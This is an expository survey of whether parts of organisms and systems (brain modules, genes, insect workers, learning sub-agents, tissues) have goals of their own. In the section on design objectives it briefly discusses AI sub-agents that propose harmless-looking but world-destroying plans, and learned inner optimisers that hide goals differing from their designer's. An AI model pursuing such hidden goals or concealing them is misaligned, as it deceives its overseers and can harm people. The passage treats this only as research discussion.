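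Alonso and colleagues infer a system's goal from its neurons' behaviour. They describe a neuron in the visual system, which responds to a few features of the scene, as "only concerned about" transmitting information on those features. A system made of such neurons transmits only information relevant to its task, so they model it as caring exclusively about performing that task. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the neurons' behaviour is "consistent with" maximising task performance. But as with the feeding circuit, the same behaviour is also consistent with serving the whole brain on limited information.

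Their evidence that systems compete is more direct. Neurons need oxygen and glucose to fire, and several experiments suggest a limit on how much of the brain can be active at once. When people do two tasks at once, they respond more slowly and make more mistakes, and the volume of active tissue is smaller than the sum of the volumes for each task alone.

The coordinator is more speculative. Alonso and colleagues tentatively place it in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain and towards the side. Parts of this region become more active when people do two tasks at once, but not when they do the same tasks one after the other. Disrupting activity there with magnetic pulses made people worse at dividing their attention. But one experiment found no extra activity in the region when people did two tasks at once. Alonso and colleagues accept that the coordinator may be spread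 over several regions, or that some other process may do its job.

Whatever coordinates the systems has incomplete information. A system usually detects what is relevant to its task before other systems do, and some brain areas are not directly connected. In the model, a person performs three tasks at once. The coordinator knows how much the first task needs but has to learn the needs of the other two from their systems. Performance on each task falls the more that what its system gets differs from what it needs, and the coordinator tries to maximise the sum of performance on the three tasks.

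Two systems are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose they share 10 units of resources, one needs 6 and the other needs 8, and the harm from a shortage is the square of its size. A coordinator that knew the needs would give them 4 and 6, leaving each 2 short, for a total harm of 8. But if the coordinator relies on reports, the first system can get 5 under the same rule by reporting a need of 8.

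Alonso and colleagues prove that the best solution in their model guarantees each system a minimum. A system can get more only if another leaves some of its own guarantee unused. If the coordinator in our example guarantees each system 5 units, both get 5, and the total harm is 1² + 3² = 10. Exaggerating no longer helps either of them. If the first had needed only 3 units, the second could have had 7.

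This solution doesn't require the systems to send elaborate messages. The coordinator supplies resources at different rates, each system uses what it needs, and a system that has used up its supply may get more. Alonso and colleagues call this "grab until satiated" and show that no more complicated procedure would do better. This simple rule may therefore be the best one available when the systems have private information and care only about their own tasks.

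In our example, though, guaranteed shares do more harm than the division a fully informed coordinator would choose. The person suffers this extra harm only because her systems would otherwise overstate their needs. Alonso and colleagues don't explain why natural selection didn't give her systems that report accurately, even though their survival depends on hers, because they take the structure of the brain as given. Livnat and Pippenger's result suggests that physiological limits may be part of the answer. Perhaps a system that tracks only its own task takes fewer resources to build, but such a system needn't also overstate what the task requires.

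The model predicts that people perform without errors if and only if their tasks are simple enough. It also predicts that a system that needed a lot in the past gets more now, because the coordinator has learned to expect high needs from it, and that the brain uses separate systems for different cognitive tasks only when those tasks are important enough. Alonso and colleagues report that experiments fit the first two predictions, and that within their framework these effects arise only when systems have private information. But a coordinator would also have to rely on past needs if its systems reported accurately but too late, or in too little detail. The experimental results are therefore better evidence that the coordinator is poorly informed than that the systems have selfish goals.

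### Modules that keep working when one is damaged

In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) ask why a divided decision maker would evolve. They compare two designs, each with three modules, over many generations. In the unitary design, all three modules connect directly to one another and jointly produce one decision. In the modular design, two modules with no direct connection each recommend an action, and the third carries out one of the recommendations.

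In this model, a module's only goal in each situation is a particular action, its inherited "reference action". Two modules advise a third, which picks whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action. Suppose the best response to a predator is to flee when it comes within 10 metres. One advisory module recommends 10 metres, but a harmful mutation has shifted the other's recommendation to 16. A second mutation has shifted the third module's reference action to 12. It picks 10, which is closer to 12 than 16 is, so the animal flees at the best distance despite both mutations. If the second mutation had shifted the reference action to 14, the animal would have fled at 16 metres.

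Bisin and Iantchev assume that every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design. In the modular design, the number of mutations that affect behaviour can't exceed the number in the module with the most mutations. If each of the three modules has one mutation, all three affect the unitary animal's behaviour and at most one affects the modular animal's. They also assume that mutations are much more often harmful than helpful, and that those affecting behaviour reduce survival and fertility. They prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if its design saves no energy.

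Much of this result depends on the assumption that a unitary brain cannot tolerate any damage. A densely connected brain might tolerate a good deal of damage if many of its connections did the same job, and the modular design's advantage would then be smaller.

Conflict here means disagreement between the advisory modules, which doesn't benefit the animal in a stable environment. It persists because selection can't remove a mutation that doesn't affect behaviour or reproduction. A large part of the population may have modules that disagree, even though nearly all the animals act alike.

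Conflict becomes useful when the environment changes in ways that animals can't detect. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry, and an animal has to act before it can tell which kind of year it is in. One action leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, and another does the reverse. If every member of a lineage takes the same action, the lineage multiplies by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, over one wet year and one dry year, so it will die out. If half its members take each action every year, they leave an average of 1.6 offspring whatever the weather, and the lineage multiplies by 2.56 over the same two years.

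The fluctuations that Bisin and Iantchev study are much smaller, but conflict helps for the same reason. Animals whose modules disagree don't all act in the same way, so an undetected change is less likely to harm all of them. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design responds more precisely to changes, though it may use more energy. They find that the modular design still does better if its own precision is above a critical level.

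In the example of wet and dry years, half the lineage takes the worse action every year. Those animals gain nothing from it, but the variety benefits the lineage. So anyone who says that conflict between parts is good for the whole has to say whether they mean the animal or the lineage. A disagreement inside one animal can be bad for that animal in a given year and still help its descendants spread.

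Bisin and Iantchev report that in other evolutionary models, by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin and by Nick Netzer, multiple selves evolved in response to particular choices our ancestors faced, and today's internal conflicts are a remnant of that past. In Bisin and Iantchev's own model, conflict doesn't depend on which choices people face, and it can still be useful today. If conflict is a remnant, someone who wants to work but keeps watching television might be better off without it. If it helps to spread risk across a population, removing it from everyone could do harm, even if removing it from one person would not.

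Bisin and Iantchev present their results as support for economic models with several selves, such as Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. But the planner and the doer have goals, and a reference action is much less than a goal because it identifies one favourite without ranking the other options. We could give the third module a utility function by scoring each action by its closeness to the module's reference action, but Bisin and Iantchev say they use distance only for convenience. Their model therefore supports dividing a decision maker into modules more than it supports giving each module a utility function.

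### Learning agents with a module for each need

Computer simulations allow a more direct comparison, because a programmer can build both kinds of agent and give them the same problem. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave artificial agents the problem of homeostasis, which meant keeping a set of physiological variables within a healthy range, as an animal does with its temperature and blood sugar. Meeting one need could interfere with meeting another.

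Both kinds of agent learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts itself to collect more reward. The standard, "monolithic" agent used a single measure of how well it was meeting all its needs. The modular agent was a collection of sub-agents, each dedicated to one need. The programmers chose the sub-agents' design objectives, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour, as one would with brain systems.

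The modular agents were much better at meeting their needs overall. They coped well when their environment changed, and they maintained homeostasis as the number of conflicting needs increased. They also explored their surroundings without outside prompting. Programmers often make a learner explore by having it occasionally act at random. Conflict between sub-agents could have a similar effect in a modular agent. For example, as the agent's water level falls, the sub-agent for water may gain influence and draw the agent away from a reliable source of food, through places it hasn't visited.

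Dulberg and colleagues attribute the agents' success with changing environments and growing numbers of needs partly to this exploration and partly to more efficient representation. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, which applies a modular approach to human behaviour, explains why representation becomes a problem. In standard reinforcement learning, computation grows exponentially with the number of variables the learner tracks. An agent with five needs, each at one of ten levels, has 100,000 possible combinations to deal with, while five modules that each track one need have only 50 levels in total. A neural network doesn't have to learn about every combination separately, so the saving is probably smaller for agents like Dulberg's.

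In principle, a single learner with a large enough network and enough experience could copy anything a modular agent does. Separate modules help because learning is limited, much as separate circuits helped our imaginary animal because nerve tissue takes resources to build and maintain. Simpler representation could explain this benefit even if the modules never disagreed, but the explanation based on exploration seems to depend more on conflict, since exploration can happen when one module pulls the agent away from what another was doing.

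Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves. The hypothesis is reasonable, but evolution may not have used the design that helps an artificial learner. Glimcher also found a single representation of value in the brain, which is evidence against the hypothesis unless the brain combines the modules' values before the stage that neuroscientists measure.

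### Whether the designer's purpose is the part's own goal

Someone could accept all of these models and still deny that the parts have goals. An engineer uses a rivet to hold metal plates together, but the rivet doesn't aim to do this, and perhaps a feeding circuit doesn't aim at food either. On this objection, the purpose belongs to the designer, and saying that the circuit wants food only describes why natural selection kept it.

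Evolution makes the objection harder to dismiss, because what selection favours and what an animal pursues can differ. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls argues that some genes influence behaviour by defining rewards and punishers, which become the animal's goals. This is more efficient than specifying actions, since the animal can choose actions that suit its circumstances. But a goal that usually helps genes survive can also lead an animal to something that doesn't. A liking for sweetness presumably helped our ancestors find sugar, but it also makes people enjoy diet drinks, which contain hardly any. If we assumed that the goal of this liking was to get sugar, because selection favoured it for that, we would wrongly expect people not to enjoy diet drinks.

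Defenders of the view can reply that we should expect this gap if parts have goals of their own, because a part may pursue its objective even when doing so harms the whole. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, describes an agent that wants to save the world and decides that it needs money. If it creates a sub-agent that tries only to make money, the sub-agent may suggest plans that appear harmless but would destroy the world to make more money. The first agent wanted money only as a means of saving the world, so a sub-agent with no goal except its designer's purpose would reject those plans.

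But a part can harm the whole without having a separate goal. A heater with a broken switch can overheat a house, but it isn't pursuing heat. The money-making sub-agent differs because it searches for plans, so it would presumably look for another if we blocked its first plan.

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* offers a test for distinguishing systems that have goals from those that don't. A system without goals moves wherever immediate forces push it, like a ball rolling into the nearest hollow. A goal-directed system can use knowledge of its surroundings to go uphill for a while in a direction that leads to a lower place later. The paper treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It also points out that we can't call one outcome better than another without specifying a measure of quality.

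The feeding circuit fails this test because it pushes for food whenever it detects food and does nothing else. The brain systems in Alonso and colleagues' model come only slightly closer to passing. They respond to their current needs, and "grab until satiated" requires no planning. Bisin and Iantchev's advisory modules only recommend the actions they inherited. All these parts have design objectives, but their behaviour gives little reason to call those objectives their own goals.

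Parts that learn are better candidates. As *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains, a reinforcement learner tries to maximise the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

Here R(t) is the reward at time t, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) discounts later rewards exponentially. If γ is 0.9, the learner should accept a loss of 2 now to gain 3 two steps later, because the discounted gain is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. A sub-agent that learned to make such sacrifices for its own need would be doing more than following an immediate push. We would still have to find out what it was pursuing, since trained systems often don't adopt their reward as a goal. For instance, a module trained to find water might have learned to head for the colour blue. Moving the water somewhere that wasn't blue would help show whether the module was pursuing water or blue.

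Some parts could even have goals that no one gave them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a system searching a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that itself searches for solutions. That solution's aim may differ from the outer system's, and it may have an incentive to hide the difference. Such a part's goal would not match any design objective, so the view couldn't be true of every part. They treat preventing such parts as an open problem, and their argument doesn't establish how often a mismatch arises.

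Engineers who build a collective out of learning agents have to deal with the difference between their own purpose and the agents' goals from the start. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) surveys large systems with little or no central control, in which each agent may run its own reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate "world utility" function measures how well the whole system has done. The designer could try to make the agents cooperate by using this function as every agent's reward, but in a system with thousands of agents, each would have trouble telling whether its own action had made a difference. An agent might learn faster from a reward that tracked its own contribution, but the designer would then have to make sure that pursuing this reward also raised the world utility.

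A model of group decisions solves a similar problem by giving credit to swing voters, whose votes decide the outcome. In a four-to-three vote, each of the four people in the majority is a swing voter, because the result would have changed if that person had switched sides. In a six-to-one vote, nobody is. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) finds that a population of self-interested imitators can evolve accurate collective judgments when swing voters provide the learning signal. Real institutions, according to the paper, may misidentify the swing voters. The voters in the model help the group judge accurately without having that as their goal, so a part's goal can differ from the purpose of the whole even when everything works as it should.

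## The view that a part's goal is its own reproduction

Genes, cells and worker ants, unlike feeding circuits and learning modules, can leave copies or descendants of their own. Many evolutionary biologists define such a part's interests by how many it leaves. Parts can conflict without reproducing separately, as Livnat and Pippenger showed, but separate reproduction gives a more specific reason to expect conflict, because the behaviour that spreads a part fastest may not be best for the whole.

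### How a gene can spread while harming its carrier

An animal usually has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each copy has an even chance of getting into any given sperm or egg. Under this rule, a gene generally leaves many copies only if its carrier has many offspring. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) describes genes that break the rule. For example, a segregation distorter interferes with the making of sperm or eggs and gets into more than half of them.

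Suppose an ordinary male has 10 offspring and passes a given copy of a gene to 5 of them on average. A distorter that gets into 90% of its carrier's sperm but leaves him with only 7 offspring reaches an average of 6.3 of them. If it has no effect in females, it will spread while it is rare, even though males that carry it have fewer offspring.

Similarly, a cell that divides without restraint leaves more descendants inside the body than its neighbours do, and may kill the body. But a cancer nearly always dies with its host, whereas a distorter can keep spreading for thousands of generations.

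Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, define a gene's "agenda" as transmitting copies of itself to future generations through the reproduction of organisms. They use "gene" to mean a physical piece of DNA, not a particular version of a gene or its place on a chromosome. Under this definition, two identical pieces of DNA in the same animal can have different agendas if they came from different parents.

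Words like "agenda" and "interest" are shorthand here. Richard Dawkins, who popularised this way of thinking in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), explained that the effects we see tend to come from genes that happen to increase their own numbers. When biologists say that a gene "favours" something, they mean that a version of the gene that promotes it would become more common.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

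A gene can also spread by making its carrier help other animals that have copies of it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea of inclusive fitness to account for this. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, define it as an individual's impact on the reproductive success of herself and all her relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a gene in one animal is also in the other because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. In most animals it is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings.

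The word "impact" prevents double counting. A bird gets no credit for chicks her sister would have raised anyway, but if her help lets her sister raise three more, those three count at half weight.

Hamilton's rule states when selection favours helping:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is the relatedness between the two. A bird that gives up one chick so that her full sister can raise three more gains on balance, because ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1. She would lose by doing the same for a half-sister, because ¼ × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1.

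Hamilton's rule explains how natural selection can produce sterile workers. According to Gardner and Grafen, selection favours individuals that have more offspring of their own, but the resulting traits look designed to maximise inclusive fitness.

### Two copies of one gene that differ over milk

The relatedness of 1/4 between half-siblings is an average. If two animals share only a mother, a gene that one of them got from her has a 1/2 chance of being in the other, while a gene from its father has no chance. Haig (1997), in *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting*, therefore gave an animal's maternal and paternal gene copies separate relatednesses.

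Suppose a young animal can take extra milk that raises its own expected reproduction by 3 units and lowers that of its mother's later young by 8. All the later young have other fathers. A gene active in the young animal might increase its demand for milk, and the case for doing so depends on what the gene's effect responds to:

| Gene copy | Relatedness to later young | Benefit | Weighted cost | Effect that selection favours |
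|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the mother | 1/2 | 3 | 4 | Leave the milk |
| From the father | 0 | 3 | 0 | Take the milk |
| Same effect whichever parent it came from | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | Take the milk |

If a gene has the same effect whichever parent it came from, selection here favours taking the milk, as it does for the paternal copy. If the cost to the later young were 16 instead of 8, the gene would gain 3 and lose 4, and selection would favour leaving the milk. The conflict between maternal and paternal copies also depends on how the mother mates. With a cost of 8, if one male fathered all her young, both copies would gain 3 and lose 4, so selection on both would favour leaving the milk. The copies conflict as long as the young animal's own father sires fewer than three-quarters of the later young.

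In genomic imprinting, a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, and often one copy is completely silent. Ågren and Patten report that Haig used game theory to show why a small disagreement could lead to complete silence. Suppose both copies of a gene make a growth substance, and the best total is 60 units for the maternal copy and 100 for the paternal copy. If each makes 40, the total is 80, so selection favours maternal copies that make less and paternal copies that make more, until the maternal copy makes none and the paternal copy makes 100. By the same reasoning, if the substance suppresses growth, the paternal copy should fall silent.

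Several mouse genes fit this pattern. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* reports that *Igf2*, *Dlk1* and *Peg1*, which are active when inherited from the father, promote fetal growth, while *H19*, *Grb10* and *CDKN1C*, which are active when inherited from the mother, suppress it. Haig and Mark Westoby outlined their evolutionary explanation in 1989, before geneticists discovered that *Igf2* was imprinted, so they didn't devise it to fit that gene.

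Prader-Willi syndrome also provides some evidence from people. Infants with the syndrome, who lack the activity of certain genes from the father, have little appetite for their mother's milk but become insatiable after weaning. Harvard Magazine's *Do maternal and paternal genes compete in children?* gives Haig's explanation that the missing genes normally promote suckling and inhibit the desire for other food. The theory directly predicts the weak suckling. The later overeating is weaker evidence because it fits the theory only if we also assume that the genes inhibit the desire for other food.

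The distribution of imprinting among animals is another clue. According to *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, some genes are imprinted in both placental mammals and marsupials, but the genes that researchers have tested in chickens, echidnas and platypuses are not. A chick can't extract more yolk from its mother once she has laid the egg, so there is less for its genes to conflict over. Echidnas and platypuses are weaker evidence because they lay eggs but then feed their young milk.

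The main rival theory explains genomic imprinting without conflict. Wolf and Hager (2006), in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, propose that offspring do better when their genes work well with their mother's. A gene copy inherited from the mother is more likely to match hers than one from the father, so selection can favour silencing the father's copy. They argue that this explains why maternally active genes seem to be so common, and that the conflict theory does not.

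The two sides have disagreed most directly over *Grb10*, a gene that affects both how much milk mouse pups demand and how much their mothers supply. The researchers who found this took it as support for coadaptation. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* argues that coadaptation can explain the gene's imprinting only in the pups. The conflict theory can also explain it in the mother's mammary tissue, because the milk supply that best spreads the genes she inherited from her mother can differ from the one that best spreads the genes from her father. But the conflict theory explains the pups' weights only if animals in the population are more closely related through their fathers than through their mothers.

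Haig (2014) adds that theories based on matching usually work only while a population maintains several versions of a gene. The conflict theory has no such requirement, so it better explains imprinting that has lasted over long stretches of evolution. The evidence for conflict is good for the growth genes. It is less clear that one theory explains all imprinting, since mice have more than 100 imprinted genes, and *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* notes that some of them affect metabolism in adults, cognition and behaviour.

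### Why queens and workers can disagree

The same arithmetic applies to the members of a colony. In ants, bees and wasps, females grow from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. A male has only his mother's genes, and he passes all of them to every daughter. If a queen mates once, her workers share all their father's genes and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so a worker's relatedness to her sisters is 3/4. Her relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, because they have none of her father's genes. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters.

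In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare predicted that workers and queens would therefore differ over how many young queens and males to raise. Suppose each takes the same amount of food to raise, and the population raises three young queens for every male. The average male then has three times as many mates as he would if the numbers were equal. A worker's relatedness to her brother is 1/4, so he is worth 3 × 1/4, or 3/4, to her, the same as a sister. She can't gain by shifting food from one to the other, so selection on workers favours a ratio of three to one. Selection on queens favours one to one, because a queen is equally related to her sons and daughters.

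If the queen mates equally with two males, her workers' average relatedness to their sisters falls to 1/2, and their preferred ratio falls to two females per male. Biologists can therefore test the theory by checking whether workers bias the brood more towards females in colonies where they all share one father than in colonies where they have different fathers. A surplus of females alone would be weaker evidence, because a colony can also benefit from producing fewer males if brothers compete for mates.

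Workers in many species can also lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Each worker is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to the queen's sons (0.25). But if the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15. Selection then favours workers that destroy one another's eggs but leave the queen's, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. In this calculation, selection favours policing once the queen has mated with more than two males.

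Honeybee workers police one another so thoroughly that almost no workers' sons survive. Gardner and Grafen explain this policing as an adaptation of the individual worker, who benefits when her mother's sons replace her half-sisters' sons, so it need not be self-sacrifice for the colony. Each worker would still do best if the others policed everyone except her.

Conflicts like these can also worsen traits on which the parts agree, as Rautiala and Gardner (2023) find in a model of an organism or group whose parts would do best with different traits. This could happen if, for instance, a mutation that shifts the sex ratio also weakens the nest. In their model, a modular design greatly reduces the harm, which is another possible advantage of modules besides those that Bisin and Iantchev proposed.

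### When a whole group can be the maximiser

Gardner and Grafen think a group does not become an agent just because selection between groups outweighs selection within them. They start from an equation by George Price that divides the change in a gene's frequency into a part due to some groups leaving more offspring than others and a part due to some members leaving more offspring than others in their own group.

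Suppose one group has 8 helpers, who leave 3 offspring each, and 2 non-helpers, who leave 4 each. A second group has 2 helpers, who leave 1 offspring each, and 8 non-helpers, who leave 2 each. The share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80% to 75% in the first and from 20% to 11% in the second. Yet across the two groups combined it rises from 50% to 52%, because the first group, which has most of the helpers, leaves 32 offspring and the second leaves 18.

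Even here, Gardner and Grafen would not treat the group as a maximiser. Selection inside each group still works against helping, so the population may settle at a level of helping that isn't best for the group.

They instead require a close match between natural selection and an optimisation problem in which the group "chooses" its traits to maximise its expected reproduction. They list six links. For example, if every group has the best possible traits, no new gene should be able to invade, and if every group falls equally short, some new gene should. Their results for three kinds of group were:

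- In groups of genetically identical members, all six links hold.
- In groups whose members differ genetically but have the same expected reproduction, four hold.
- In groups whose members differ genetically and can compete, none is guaranteed.

The second kind loses two links because a single mutant may be unable to improve a group. If the improvement needs most members to carry a new gene, a rare mutant among ordinary members gains nothing, and the population can remain without the improvement.

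This left out the insect colonies for which biologists first used the word "superorganism", because queens and workers are not identical and do not reproduce equally. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the theory to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. If the workers' genes play a role, the workers must have some relatedness to the queen above zero, however small, because a gene for building better nests can spread only if the queen also carries it and passes it on.

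They reach this result partly by allowing a whole colony with new traits to enter the population, perhaps by migration, whereas Gardner and Grafen introduced new genes one individual at a time. They suggest that their method would also restore the missing links in the second kind of group.

The conditions are still hard to meet. If workers lay eggs or a colony has several queens, selection can act within the colony and all six links fail. Twyman and Gardner say that biologists have found complete control of reproduction by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. Their model also leaves out the difference between males and females, so it doesn't rule out conflict over the sex ratio. A colony could act almost as a single maximiser when building its nest while its members still conflict over whether to raise sons or daughters.

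Gardner and Grafen accept that no real group meets their conditions exactly, but think the honeybee colony comes close enough for most purposes. On their account, however, policing itself can't be an adaptation of the colony, because the colony becomes a maximiser only after something like policing has suppressed competition within it.

### How an organism can remain an agent

The same difficulty arises for an animal's body as for a colony, because the animal's genes don't all have the same interests. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that treating an organism as an agent requires "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all serve one overall goal, usually survival and reproduction. A biologist can sensibly ask what an animal is trying to achieve if its heart, eyes and fear of predators all help it leave descendants, but the question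 would have no single answer if half of its traits served a different goal.

Unity of purpose isn't enough to make something an agent, however, since a robot lawnmower has it too, as Desmond (2023) points out in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. One could regard the lawnmower's designer as the real source of its behaviour, but the same argument would make natural selection the real source of an organism's behaviour. Unity may still be necessary, and it can fail, as in the milk example. The animal's maternal genes favour leaving the milk and its paternal genes favour taking it, so it is unclear what would serve the animal's own goal.

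One solution, from Alan Grafen, is to identify an individual's interests with those of the largest group of genes that share the same route into the next generation. Most genes have the same effect whichever parent they came from, so in our example the animal's interest would be to take the milk. *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) objects that imprinting and the reshuffling of genes may leave no dominant group in some dealings among relatives. It suggests thinking of the individual as an arbiter among competing interests.

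Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) argue in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* that an organism can usually remain the main fitness-maximising agent despite such conflicts. They distinguish selfish elements that distort transmission, like the gene in 90% of the sperm, from those that distort the organism's traits, like a paternal gene that raises the demand for milk. Both kinds face limits, most obviously because they usually need their carrier to survive and reproduce, which aligns their interests with the carrier's.

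The organism can also enforce cooperation. In the earlier example, the distorter reduced a male's offspring from 10 to 7. A typical gene on another chromosome then reaches 3.5 of his offspring instead of 5, so selection favours a gene there that switches the distorter off. Selection favours such suppressors across nearly all the rest of the genome, and more strongly the more harm the distorter does.

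Schenkel, Patten and Ågren find in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* that mating systems, population structure and the replacement of lost young can weaken these limits. Suppose a mother conceives six young but can feed only four. If a selfish element kills two embryos that lack it, she may still raise four, because two would have died anyway. Whether an organism is unified enough to count as an agent is therefore partly a matter of degree, and Patten and colleagues call for ways to measure both its internal conflicts and its unity.

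### Whether a gene has anything like a utility function

A gene's fitness resembles a utility function in that both assign higher numbers to whatever the theory says should prevail. But a gene doesn't choose among options, as someone with a utility function does. The biologist is the one comparing them. In young animals, selection favored versions of a gene that reduced the demand for milk when inherited from the mother, because over many generations those versions left more copies than versions that didn't.

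Selection also doesn't always maximise a population's average fitness. Ågren and Patten note that P. A. P. Moran proved in the 1960s that selection alone can reduce it. Even when average fitness doesn't fall, the best outcome may be impossible. If animals with two different versions of a gene are the healthiest, some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version, so the whole population can't have the best combination.

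Utility and fitness are also measured on different scales. Adding 10 to every utility leaves a person's choices unchanged, but adding 10 to every fitness changes how quickly a gene version spreads. A version that leaves 2 copies for every 1 left by its rival will spread much faster than one that leaves 12 for every 11, though each outcompetes its rival.

A gene's interest may not predict which version of the gene spreads. Female mammals have two X chromosomes and males have one, so a gene on the X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females. Yet Ågren and Patten describe a model in which the X chromosome accumulates genes that help males at the expense of females.

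Suppose a new version of a gene helps one sex and harms the other. In a female, one copy has 80% of the benefit or 20% of the harm of two copies. A male has only one copy, and it has the full effect. If both effects are small, a version that helps males can spread when the benefit is more than 40% of the harm, but one that helps females needs a benefit of more than 62.5% of the harm. If a male's single copy instead has the same effect as a female's single copy, the thresholds become 50% and 12.5%, so versions that help females spread more easily. The gene's interest in being reproduced is the same in both cases, but how easily it can spread depends on how the gene works.

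Critics think biologists would do better without this language. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth objected that genes do not "want" anything, and that evolution is a mechanical process of changing gene frequencies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that thinking about little agents with agendas can be useful, but calls it a trap, because people find it hard to stop.

Defenders reply that nobody thinks DNA has intentions, and that they can always translate the shorthand back into statements about gene frequencies. Ågren and Patten recommend "licensed anthropomorphizing", in which a biologist asks, for example, what she would do to get passed on if she were a gene on the X chromosome, and then licenses the exercise by building a mathematical model to check her answer. In their view, biologists used this approach to identify conflict between the two gene copies as the source of imprinting,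 which standard population genetics tended to obscure. They also give a case where the approach seems to mislead. The reasoning that predicts conflict between mitochondria and genes in the cell's nucleus should also apply to chloroplasts in plants, but such conflicts seem to be very rare there.

This is a good defence of the method. It doesn't show that a gene has a utility function in the sense that a person does, and Ågren and Patten don't need it to. Of the four meanings of "utility", only reproductive fitness applies to a gene. A worker ant, however, chooses between eggs and between nests. Her choices might reveal preferences that fail to maximise her inclusive fitness, for instance if she destroyed any egg with an unfamiliar smell, including some of the queen's. The view that her goal is her own reproduction, even if that includes her relatives' reproduction, would then explain how she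 came to have her preferences but would not describe them correctly.

### Selfish goals in the mind

The psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh extended the idea to motives in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). On their account, an active goal steers a person's attention and actions towards its own completion. It can do this without her awareness and against her other interests, much as a selfish gene can spread at its carrier's expense. The woman who sits down to work and ends up watching television could have two such goals, each steering her towards its own completion.

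Unlike a distorter gene, which prevails by leaving more copies of itself, a goal can prevail without leaving any, and a person may stop pursuing it once she has achieved it. So something other than reproduction must explain why one goal gains control and another doesn't.

In a commentary on Huang and Bargh, Ainslie answered that selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward. A goal can work against what the woman wants in the long run, but it has to offer her some reward or it will lose to a goal that does. On this view, watching television wins at eight o'clock because it promises more reward at that moment. The goal is then much like one of Ainslie's interests, and its independence is limited because the whole organism supplies the reward that keeps it going.

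The sudden urges that Berridge and Aldridge describe also depend on a past reward, even though they can drive someone to pursue something she won't enjoy.

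## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts the part

We can often predict what a gene or a motive will do by assuming it has a goal, even though genes don't make choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a thing has a goal to the extent that this kind of prediction works. He calls this approach the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what such an agent would do. We could instead take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics, or take the design stance and predict its behaviour from its purpose.

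*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

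On this view, a part can have a goal without planning. The feeding circuit in our earlier example is more like the thermostat, because "promote eating when there is food" is as simple as "get the animal to eat" and predicts the same behaviour. A white blood cell that chased a bacterium around obstacles would be a better candidate for having a goal. Predicting its path from its molecules would take an enormous calculation, but anyone who assumed it was trying to catch the bacterium could guess its next turn.

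### Goals in cells and tissues

The biologist Michael Levin has developed a version of this view for living tissue. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he takes the word "goal" from cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. A goal in this sense is a state that a system acts to reach or restore. A thermostat's goal is its set temperature, and a tissue's goal might be the shape of an organ.

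Levin cares about control as well as prediction, and places systems along an "axis of persuadability". To change what a mechanical clock does, we have to alter its parts. With a thermostat, we only have to change the setpoint, and we don't need to know how it will get the room to the new temperature. We can train an animal with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and we can change a person's plans with an argument. Levin thinks that experiments should decide where a tissue belongs on the axis, by testing which approach gives the most prediction and control for the least knowledge and effort. We gain nothing by crediting a thermostat with hopes, but if we treat a tissue like a clock, we may have to manage every cell.

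One of his examples is the planarian, a flatworm. When experimenters cut a planarian into pieces, each piece regrows and remodels exactly what it needs to become a complete worm. A head and a tail have to grow different parts, so they reach the same end by different routes. Someone who assumes that each piece is restoring a whole worm can predict what it will grow without knowing how its cells do it. Worms that regrew from the tails of trained worms also kept some of what the originals had learned.

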